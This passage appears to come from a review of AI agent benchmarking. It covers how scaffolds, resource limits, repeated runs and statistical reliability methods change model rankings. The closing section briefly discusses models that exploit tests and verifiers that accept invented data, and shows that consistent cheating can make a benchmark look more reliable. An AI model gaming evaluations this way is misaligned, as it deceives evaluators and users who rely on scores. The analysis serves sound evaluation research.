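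Six reversals out of nine is the most this design can produce, because at least two of the three scaffolds must put any given pair of models in the same order. If the models were identical and chance alone decided their order, the expected number would be 4.5 reversals. The reversals between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 also depend on a one-task difference in the improved scaffold. Both models solved 59 tasks in their first run, and Kimi K2.6 solved one more than GPT-5.4 in the second.

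In the logs, agents using the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned or broke tests that had previously passed. With the improved scaffold, they wrote smaller patches that broke less. The checks in the full scaffold caught failed edits and test commands that had not tested anything. These differences may explain why the scores rose, but each scaffold changes several features at once, so the experiment cannot measure how much any single feature contributed.

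### How much could be noise

With 100 tasks and a pass rate near 58%, the standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{100}}\approx 4.9\text{ percentage points}.$$

Running each combination a second time barely reduces this, because the second run uses the same 100 tasks. The repeat averages out luck within attempts, but there was little such luck, since the two totals never differed by more than one task. If just ten of the tasks had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the totals would typically differ by about two.

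Using the same tasks throughout does help with comparisons, because a task that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for the others too. Suppose that GLM-5.1's 13-point gain from the minimal to the full scaffold consisted of 18 tasks gained and 5 lost. (These two counts are invented.) The standard error of the gain would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{18+5-13^2/100}}{100}\approx 4.6\text{ percentage points},$$

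compared with about 7 if the two scores came from separate sets of tasks. A gain of 13 points would then be nearly three standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain. All three models also improved at both steps. But differences between models within a scaffold were only 2.5 to 5 points from best to worst, which at this level of noise could easily be chance.

The experiment gives good evidence that the full scaffold beats the minimal one, but almost none about which model is best. The ratio of 7.8 is also unreliable, because its denominator is small and may be mostly noise. The ratio is 8.7 in one run and 6.8 in the other.

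The choice of models and scaffolds matters even more than the noise. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were nearly tied and scaffolds they had designed to differ, so a high ratio was likely. They say they do not expect 7.8 to hold everywhere, and they limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable strength. This narrower thesis is less surprising than the headline ratio, but still useful to someone choosing among the top few models on a leaderboard.

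### A wider range of models

Shi and colleagues found that scores varied more between models than between scaffolds, which appears to contradict the large Harbor evaluation described earlier. They tested eight models, ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in both Terminus-2 and its own company's scaffold. They then used a regression that accounted for benchmark difficulty to estimate an average effect for each model and each scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart, 5.2 times the 0.087 gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

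The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues compared variances among three similar models, while Shi and colleagues compared ranges among models of very different strength. In Zhang and colleagues' three-by-three table, the scaffolds' average scores range from 53.2% to 63.2%, and the models' averages from 57.2% to 59.0%. The scaffold effect is about the same size in both studies, at 10 points in Zhang and colleagues' and 9 in Shi and colleagues', but the gap between models is less than 2 points in the first and 45 in the second.

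The similarity of the scaffold effects may be partly a coincidence. Harbor's 54 benchmarks include exam questions that its developers adapted for agents, and a scaffold probably helps less with these than with a long coding job. Thirteen of the benchmarks were also largely saturated, with the best scores above 90%, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to help. Still, Shi and colleagues found a consistent scaffold effect using principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns of variation in a table of scores. The largest pattern accounted for 67% of the variation and followed general ability. The second accounted for 10% and separated all eight results in company scaffolds from all eight in Terminus-2.

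In a third experiment, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in each of seven existing scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on 274 office and software tasks. The scores give partial credit for completed parts of a task. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

The published scores can show the effect of narrowing the group of models. Eight of the ten models have similar averages, and the other two, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, have much lower ones.

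| Experiment | Range of scaffold averages | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 10.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Yao and colleagues, eight similar models | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 7.2 points | 17.9 points |
| Shi and colleagues, eight models from weak to strong | 8.7 points | 45.1 points |

The scoring differs between studies, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the range between models clearly varies much more than the range between scaffolds, and it depends heavily on which models a study includes.

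Zhang and colleagues say that a factorial experiment with comparable models could refute their thesis, and the eight similar models provide a partial test. Repeating their variance calculation on these eight gives 4.3 between scaffolds and 4.5 between models, a ratio of about 1 rather than 7.8. The ratio is probably lower because all seven scaffolds are working products, and none is as bare as the minimal scaffold in the smaller experiment. In this group, scaffold choice still matters about as much as model choice. However, Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, and choosing the eight closest models after seeing the scores makes the differences between models look smaller.

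### Does each model need its own scaffold?

The best scaffold in *Harness-Bench* varied by model, and six of the seven were the best for at least one model. Models did not always score highest in their own company's scaffold. None of the three OpenAI models scored highest in OpenAI's Codex, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in five of the other six scaffolds than in Codex.

When seven scaffolds have similar scores, luck may decide which comes first. Yao and colleagues tested for this by choosing the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and then scoring those choices on other tasks. Compared with using a single scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Most of the models' apparent scaffold preferences in average score were therefore useless for choosing a scaffold for new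 tasks, although matching scaffolds to models did help somewhat with completing tasks in full.

Some mismatches between model and scaffold are real, however. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Yao and colleagues examined 261 of its attempts in each scaffold and found that in Goose it made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, all but one of them to a file-reading tool. OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose the model has to read text files through the command line. Other models adapted, but Qwen3.8-27B often failed to produce finished files even after it had found a way to read the inputs. This is partly a weakness of the model, because adapting to unfamiliar tools is a useful ability. But someone who tested it only in Goose would badly underestimate what it could do with different tools.

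Shi and colleagues found more of an advantage for company scaffolds in a later test on 82 hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 in Claude Code and 13 in Terminus-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 in Gemini CLI and 9 in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.5 solved seven more in Codex than in Terminus-2. Six models from other companies also ran in Claude Code. None solved more than one extra task there compared with Terminus-2, and three solved fewer. This fits the idea that Claude Code suits Claude particularly well, but those six models solved at most eight tasks in either scaffold, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

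### Specialised and general scaffolds

HAL compared scaffolds built for a single benchmark with its general-purpose scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues report that CORE-Agent beat the general scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, and SWE-Agent beat it in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent but 34% with the general scaffold, and GPT-5 at medium reasoning scored 46% with SWE-Agent but 12% with the general scaffold.

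The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so it may have done less work as well as work less suited to the tasks. The 12 comparisons on each benchmark are not independent, because they share tasks and some use the same model at two reasoning settings. Even so, gaps of 34 points on 50 tasks are too large to attribute to chance. This general scaffold was therefore a poor way to measure what these models could do on coding tasks.

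Specialised scaffolds are not always better. On CORE-Bench, as described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 later scored higher with the scaffold based on Claude Code than with the specialised CORE-Agent. Part of the rise to 95.5% came from HAL's developers correcting grading errors, but a specialised scaffold that helped most models in 2025 still limited a newer one. Before the switch, a reader could have taken Opus 4.5's score with CORE-Agent as a sign that the model still had trouble reproducing scientific results.

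HAL's results on Online Mind2Web suggest that the fit between model and scaffold matters on the web too. Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also found that testing Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. They give this ninefold difference as an example of how much scaffolds matter, but the models also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

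### Similar pass rates at very different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Vats and Golev, provides a cleaner comparison of token use. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Within each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

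On 50 tasks, a difference of 8 points is four tasks, so the study could have missed moderate effects on the pass rate. The difference in tokens is much harder to dismiss. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing, such as OpenCode agents idling in a loop until time ran out. These patterns appeared with both models, so Vats and Golev attribute them to the scaffolds. A leaderboard with only pass rates would show these systems as nearly equal, even though a user would notice the difference in waiting time and cost.

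A similar experiment on TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, shows how easily a small study can suggest large effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in its four built-in scaffolds. Changing the scaffold altered a model's success rate by up to 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

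Each combination covered only 15 tasks, however, so 26.7 points is four tasks. The differences were not statistically significant, and the noise between single trials was about as large as the differences between scaffolds. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance in outcomes and the model for 0.8%. If neither mattered, chance could still produce average shares of up to about 1.7% for the scaffold and 1.1% for the model in an experiment of this size. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who call the figures estimates only, suggest that the scaffold matters more than the model here, but the data are too limited to support even that ordering.

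### Memory and processor limits

Scores can also change when both the model and the scaffold stay the same. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the resources the benchmark recommends and stopped it as soon as it used more. The loosest setting had no limit.

Container software usually has two memory settings: how much a container is guaranteed, and how much it can use before it is killed. Anthropic originally set these to the same value, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, whose hosting service tolerates such spikes. Two evaluators could therefore follow the same written specification and still test agents under different conditions.

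Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of attempts to 2.1%. The pass rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the pass rate by almost 4 points, because the extra resources also let agents use methods that had been impossible before.

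One task, for example, is to fit a Bayesian network, which is a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing large data-science packages, which use up the memory before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A tight memory limit favours the second approach, while a generous one allows both. Neither limit is obviously correct, since efficiency is a useful skill but many programmers have plenty of memory.

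The 6-point difference between the strictest and loosest settings is unlikely to be chance, but it compares two extremes, and the moderate settings differed by just under 2 points. On SWE-bench, Anthropic increased memory up to fivefold across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and scores rose by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

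Anthropic recommends doubting any lead below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This rule is sensible for Terminal-Bench, but other benchmarks may need a different margin. Anthropic also suggests that benchmark designers specify both the guaranteed amount and the kill limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

### ARC-AGI-3 and what the agent remembers

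A recent case concerns memory in a different sense. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. The score depends partly on how many actions an agent needs compared with human players.

ARC Prize originally ran every model in a deliberately plain scaffold. After each action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. When the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and the scaffold summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from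 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, though the company has an interest in a higher score. In the plain scaffold, the model had to work out the game again at every move because it had no access to the reasoning behind its earlier choices. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their past reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach without company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

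In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that it does not publish:

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

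The best scores in the standard and adapted scaffolds are 37 points apart, and at the low reasoning setting the gap is more than 80 points. A higher reasoning setting usually raises the score a lot in the standard scaffold but hardly matters in the adapted one, though scores so close to 100% may hide a difference. The adapted scaffold also cost less at every setting. Across the public and unpublished games, GPT-6 Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting in both scaffolds, and on those its runs in the adapted scaffold were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

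The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, and writing good notes is a real skill, so the adapted score shouldn't simply be treated as the true one. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold. But using the same scaffold for every company puts some models at a greater disadvantage, because a model that relies on its hidden reasoning loses more when the scaffold discards that reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels. This seems right, because one score alone would have made GPT-6 Astra look as if it were either far from solving the benchmark or had already solved it.

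### What locked and factorial comparisons can answer

ARC Prize uses its standard scaffold for locked-scaffold comparisons, in which every model runs in the same scaffold. Such a comparison can show which model does best in that scaffold. It is relatively cheap, and it prevents a company from gaining an advantage through better engineering around its model. But it doesn't show how much the scaffold affects the results, or whether the models would rank in the same order in another scaffold.

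A locked scaffold can completely hide the models' abilities. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues showed this with ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent downloads pages of trade records, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original scaffold did nearly all of this itself, including retrying failed downloads and requesting each new page. When seven models used it for one type of task, they submitted the same data every time. A script with no language model had already scored 96.8 on the benchmark, compared with 97.5 for the two leading models.

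The researchers then gave the models control of these steps and measured how accurately each reproduced the correct records, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four models scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. The new scaffold also required models to write out all the cleaned records, and some low scores probably reflect trouble doing that. In another part of the study, Llama-3.3-70B fetched most of the data but submitted nothing. Letting models make more of the decisions therefore reveals differences between them, but not necessarily in the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

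A factorial comparison can estimate the model's effect, the scaffold's effect and the fit between them, which statisticians call the interaction. The smallest version has two models and two scaffolds. Taking GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in the minimal and full scaffolds from the earlier table, the interaction is the difference between their gains:

$$(65.5-52.5)-(63.5-55.0)=13.0-8.5=4.5\text{ percentage points}.$$

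GLM-5.1 gained 4.5 points more from the full scaffold than GPT-5.4 did, so the measured gap between the models depended on the scaffold. If both had gained equally, a comparison locked to one scaffold would have been enough to measure that gap.

To measure the scaffold's effect, an experiment has to keep everything else constant, including the tasks, containers, time limits and verifier. It also has to run every model in every scaffold. Harbor's largest evaluation did not, since no model ran in a rival company's scaffold. The scaffolds have to differ in some relevant way, because two nearly identical ones would make the effect look negligible.

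Factorial experiments need not be expensive. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their final results at about $216. Precision is a bigger problem, because an interaction is the difference between two gains and contains the noise from both. With the standard error of 4.6 points assumed above for each gain, the interaction would have a standard error of about 6.5 points if the two errors were independent. The true value of the 4.5-point interaction could therefore be zero. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take roughly 1,000 tasks, twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

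## Statistical studies of what leaderboard rankings can show

Researchers can also learn a lot from leaderboards without running any agents. SWE-bench, HAL and Terminal-Bench publish whether each agent passed each task, as well as its total score. Researchers can use these results to work out whether two agents solved the same tasks, and how much a ranking depends on the tasks and scaffolds used.

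Such a reanalysis costs almost nothing and can cover far more systems than an experiment. But different teams built the systems, so the published results can't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The leaderboard comparisons in the previous section have the same weakness.

### Neighbours on a leaderboard

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 254 SWE-bench submissions in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. In July 2026 the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solved 378 tasks and neither solved 86, so they differed on only 36, with each solving 18 that the other did not.

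Only the tasks on which two agents differ can help to show which is better. If the agents are equally good, each of those tasks is equally likely to favour either one. Let b be the number of tasks that only agent 1 solved, and c the number that only agent 2 solved. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap roughly when

$$|b-c|>1.96\sqrt{b+c}.$$

If two agents' results differ on 36 tasks, one agent would have to lead by about 12 tasks, or 2.4 percentage points, for the test to separate them. Liu and colleagues applied an exact version of the test to each pair of neighbours in the top thirty and could not separate any of the 29 pairs. The median gap between neighbours was one task.

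Of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty entries, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after a strict correction for testing so many pairs. The leaderboard can therefore distinguish some entries that are far apart, but the order of neighbours is close to arbitrary. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very slowly, because the top ten entries all solved the same 285 existing tasks and all failed another 51. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 such tasks.

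The winner's score is also likely to be too high. When several agents are about equally able, the one that the tasks happen to suit tends to come first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this "winner's curse" on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries on them. They did this 5,000 times, each time measuring how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, they put the excess at 0.9 points.

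The advances that developers announce are also small. In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also checked their correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

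### Repeated attempts at the same task

Terminal-Bench calls for five attempts at each task, which produces more results without adding tasks. A 2026 reanalysis of its version 2.0 leaderboard covered 52,104 attempts by 26 agents. After accounting for attempts that shared a task, it found a statistically detectable difference in 1 of the 25 pairs of agents ranked next to each other, and in 77% of all 325 possible pairs. Treating every attempt as independent would have made the margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

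Suppose that an agent attempts 89 tasks five times each and passes 60% of the time. If all 445 attempts were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{445}}\approx2.3\text{ percentage points}.$$

But repeating the same tasks adds little new information, as in the three-by-three experiment described earlier. The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures how alike the attempts on one task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than attempts on different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With R attempts per task, the correct standard error is larger by a factor of

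$$\sqrt{1+(R-1)r}.$$

The Terminal-Bench reanalysis found correlations between 0.5 and 0.8. If r is 0.65, the standard error for five attempts rises by a factor of 1.9, from 2.3 points to 4.4. A 6-point lead that might look convincing with the smaller error might then look unremarkable.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) confirmed the formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 programming problems that 16 models answered five times each. The median correlation was 0.744, which implies that naive margins are too narrow by a factor of 1.99, and the measured factor was 2.05. The study used single answers rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same.

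Their data also show that repeating runs adds little precision. On average, models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% compared with a single run. The maximum reduction would be larger for models with more random sampling, or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

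The larger margin is right for predicting performance on similar tasks. A reader who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark has no uncertainty about which tasks to include, and for that reader Zhou and colleagues found the naive margin about twice as wide as it should be.

### Deciding what counts as signal

These margins of error account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of scaffold. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational and psychological testing, can account for both. It splits the variation in scores by cause, so researchers can then work out which parts matter for a particular claim.

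An agent benchmark can be compared to an essay exam in which the models are the students, the tasks are the questions and the scaffolds are the examiners. Marks vary because students differ, some questions are harder and some examiners are stricter. A strict examiner who marks everyone lowers all the marks without changing the order of the students, but an examiner who happens to like one student's style can change the order.

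Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this theory to agent leaderboards. For someone choosing a product, a model that works unusually well in one scaffold is a real advantage, so that part of the variation is signal. For someone ranking the models themselves, it is noise, because the advantage may disappear in another scaffold. The reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

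$$E\rho^2_M=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{IMA,e}}{n_i n_a}}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $E\rho^2_M$ is the reliability, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).
- $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- $\sigma^2_{IM}$ is the model–task variance, which is large if different models are good at different tasks.
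- $\sigma^2_{MA}$ is the model–scaffold variance, which is large if different models suit different scaffolds.
- $\sigma^2_{IMA,e}$ is the residual. It combines luck within an attempt with anything peculiar to one model, task and scaffold together.
- $n_i$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds.

The formula leaves out the general difficulty of the tasks and the general strength of the scaffolds, which cancel out if every model is tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues measure the variances in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. On that scale, the residual variance is conventionally π²/3, or about 3.29.

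Take an invented benchmark on which the model, model–task and model–scaffold variances are all 1. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3.29}{50\times2}}=\frac{1}{1.553}\approx0.64.$$

Nearly all of the noise comes from the 1/2, which depends only on the number of scaffolds. The table shows the effect of adding tasks or scaffolds. Its last column gives the chance that the benchmark ranks two randomly chosen models correctly, assuming that abilities and errors follow bell curves.

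| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 50 | 4 | 0.78 | 84% |

Two more scaffolds therefore help much more than any number of extra tasks. The same benchmark would rank complete systems very well. For that claim, differences between scaffolds and the fit between model and scaffold move into the signal, and the formula becomes

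$$E\rho^2_{MA}=\frac{\sigma^2_M+\sigma^2_A+\sigma^2_{MA}}{\sigma^2_M+\sigma^2_A+\sigma^2_{MA}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}+\sigma^2_{IA}+\sigma^2_{IMA,e}}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_A$ is the variance between scaffolds and $\sigma^2_{IA}$ is the scaffold–task variance. If both are also 1, the reliability for systems is 3/(3 + 5.29/50), or 0.97.

### What the leaderboard data show

Hardy and colleagues fitted these variances to 29,923 attempts from HAL, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. They count a model at two reasoning settings as two models. Their estimates for each benchmark were:

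| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
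| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. Their rankings of models are less reliable, ranging from 0.148 to 0.841. By the conversion used in the invented example, a reliability of 0.148 means a 63% chance of putting two models in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, with the largest gain on TAU-bench Airline.

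They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would match if both scaffolds ran on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals are wide but do not overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is better established than either figure.

Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks is more effective than adding tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues project that if the same number of tasks came from all nine benchmarks instead of one, reliability would rise from about 0.44 to 0.75. Average values from their analysis show why. The variance between models is about 0.61, the model–benchmark variance 0.27, the model–scaffold variance 0.13, and the variance peculiar to one model, benchmark and scaffold together 0.30. With one scaffold and unlimited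 tasks, a single benchmark would give

$$\frac{0.61}{0.61+0.27+0.13+0.30}\approx0.47,$$

and nine benchmarks would give

$$\frac{0.61}{0.61+\frac{0.27}{9}+0.13+\frac{0.30}{9}}\approx0.76.$$

These rough figures are close to the published projections. Using nine benchmarks averages out any advantage a model has on only one of them. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give an estimated reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. But the 0.75 applies to a ranking of general ability across varied agent tasks. Web-browsing tasks can't be expected to help someone find out which model is best at fixing software.

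A reliable ranking can also come with unreliable scores, because a harder set of tasks can lower every score without changing the order. Hardy and colleagues measured whether the scores themselves would stay the same and found reliability near zero on several benchmarks. These data are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, such as 50%.

### Too few scaffolds

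The estimates for models depend on the model–scaffold variance, which is the hardest part to estimate from HAL's data. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models ran in 14 model–scaffold combinations, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The USACO value of 0.375 must therefore depend heavily on the assumptions in Hardy and colleagues' analysis. They acknowledge that their claims about scaffolds on individual benchmarks are weaker than those from the pooled data.

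HAL also pairs general scaffolds with specialised ones, and two ordinary commercial scaffolds might produce more similar model rankings. HAL rarely repeated a combination of task, model and scaffold, so the analysis cannot separate chance variation between attempts from a real effect specific to that combination.

The result also depends on which models are compared, as in the scaffold experiments, so a low value in the table does not prove that a benchmark is badly designed.

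This kind of analysis can become uninformative with even less data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to tests of models' safety, using 80 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. It estimated the reliability at 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the true value could be close to zero or high enough for most purposes.

### Separating model ability from scaffold ability

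*Item response theory*, which also comes from exam design, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted it to agents by splitting ability into two parts. The probability that model m in scaffold s solves task j is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ is the scaffold's contribution and $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty. If the combined ability equals the difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If it is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. This makes it possible to link different leaderboards, because the same models and scaffolds appear on several of them even when the same combinations do not. It also yields predictions for combinations that nobody has run.

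The formula assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested this by adding a term for each particular pair of model and scaffold, and then measured how much of the variance in ability belonged to each part:

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
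| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The figures for all the SWE-bench Verified runs are hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other and score well, either could be responsible, and the estimated split between them depends on the statistical assumptions. The 35 overlapping runs avoid this problem because each of their models ran in at least two scaffolds and each scaffold ran at least two models. But with so few runs, the interval for the scaffold's share is 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench figures are more precise, with an interval of 82% to 93% for the model's share.

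The term for model-scaffold pairs was statistically necessary on both benchmarks, so scaffolds do not help all models equally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result among the overlapping runs, 53%, in the scaffold built by EPAM, a software company. GPT-4o reached 26% in the same scaffold, against 38% to 39% in two others. Liu and colleagues also found that six of nine such differences were significant. But the pair effects are small on average. For 102 Terminal-Bench runs left out of the analysis, Bulut predicted the pass rate from the model and scaffold with an average error of 4.1 points. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 4.9 points.

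Part of the pair term comes from differences unrelated to how well the scaffold and model fit together. Liu and colleagues point to three submissions with the same scaffold name and model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) that solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The scaffold had probably changed between submissions.

Models' 88% share on Terminal-Bench corresponds to a much higher reliability than those from HAL. Putting Bulut's Terminal-Bench variances (2.40 for models and 0.10 for pairs) into Hardy and colleagues' formula, with one scaffold and unlimited tasks, gives a reliability of 2.40/2.50, or 0.96. The variance between models is about four times as large as in the pooled HAL data, so differences between scaffolds affect the ranking less. Terminal-Bench's scaffolds may also resemble one another more than HAL's general and specialised ones do.

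### Reliability and validity

A ranking can be reliable without being *valid*, that is, without measuring what people think it measures. These analyses all assume that each recorded pass is real, so they address only reliability.

Some errors in the records are easy to find. Bulut discarded one run whose file marked every task as failed although its reported score was 69.6%, and another with a similar contradiction. Including these two runs would have raised the estimated pair variance more than fivefold. An unearned pass is much harder to spot because a table of verdicts records it the same way as a genuine one.

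Faulty tasks can also distort the results. The Terminal-Bench reanalyses used version 2.0, which still contained the 28 faulty tasks mentioned earlier that Terminal-Bench later repaired. Buchanan and colleagues report that the instructions didn't match the tests in 16 of them and that 8 had problems in their environments. A separate audit found that a missing program made Claude Code crash. Fixing the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A statistical analysis of the original verdicts would have counted those crashes as a weakness of the scaffold.

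Consistent cheating is worse, because it can make a ranking more reliable. Return to the invented benchmark with 50 tasks and two scaffolds, where reliability was 0.64. Suppose that models also differ in how readily they exploit the tests, that this tendency has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to ability, and that it carries over from task to task and scaffold to scaffold. The formula cannot distinguish it from ability, so the variance between models rises from 1 to 2, and reliability becomes

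$$\frac{2}{2+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3.29}{100}}\approx0.78.$$

Yet only 1 of the 2 units in the numerator is ability. The squared correlation between scores and real ability falls from 0.64 to 1/2.553, or 0.39, and the chance of ranking two models correctly by ability falls from 80% to 72%. An evaluator who looked only at reliability would think the benchmark had improved.

A verifier can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. ComtradeBench's original scoring script was repeatable, but it checked only the form of a submission and never compared the records with the right answers. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues submitted one correct set of trade records and one entirely invented set, both scored 0.987.

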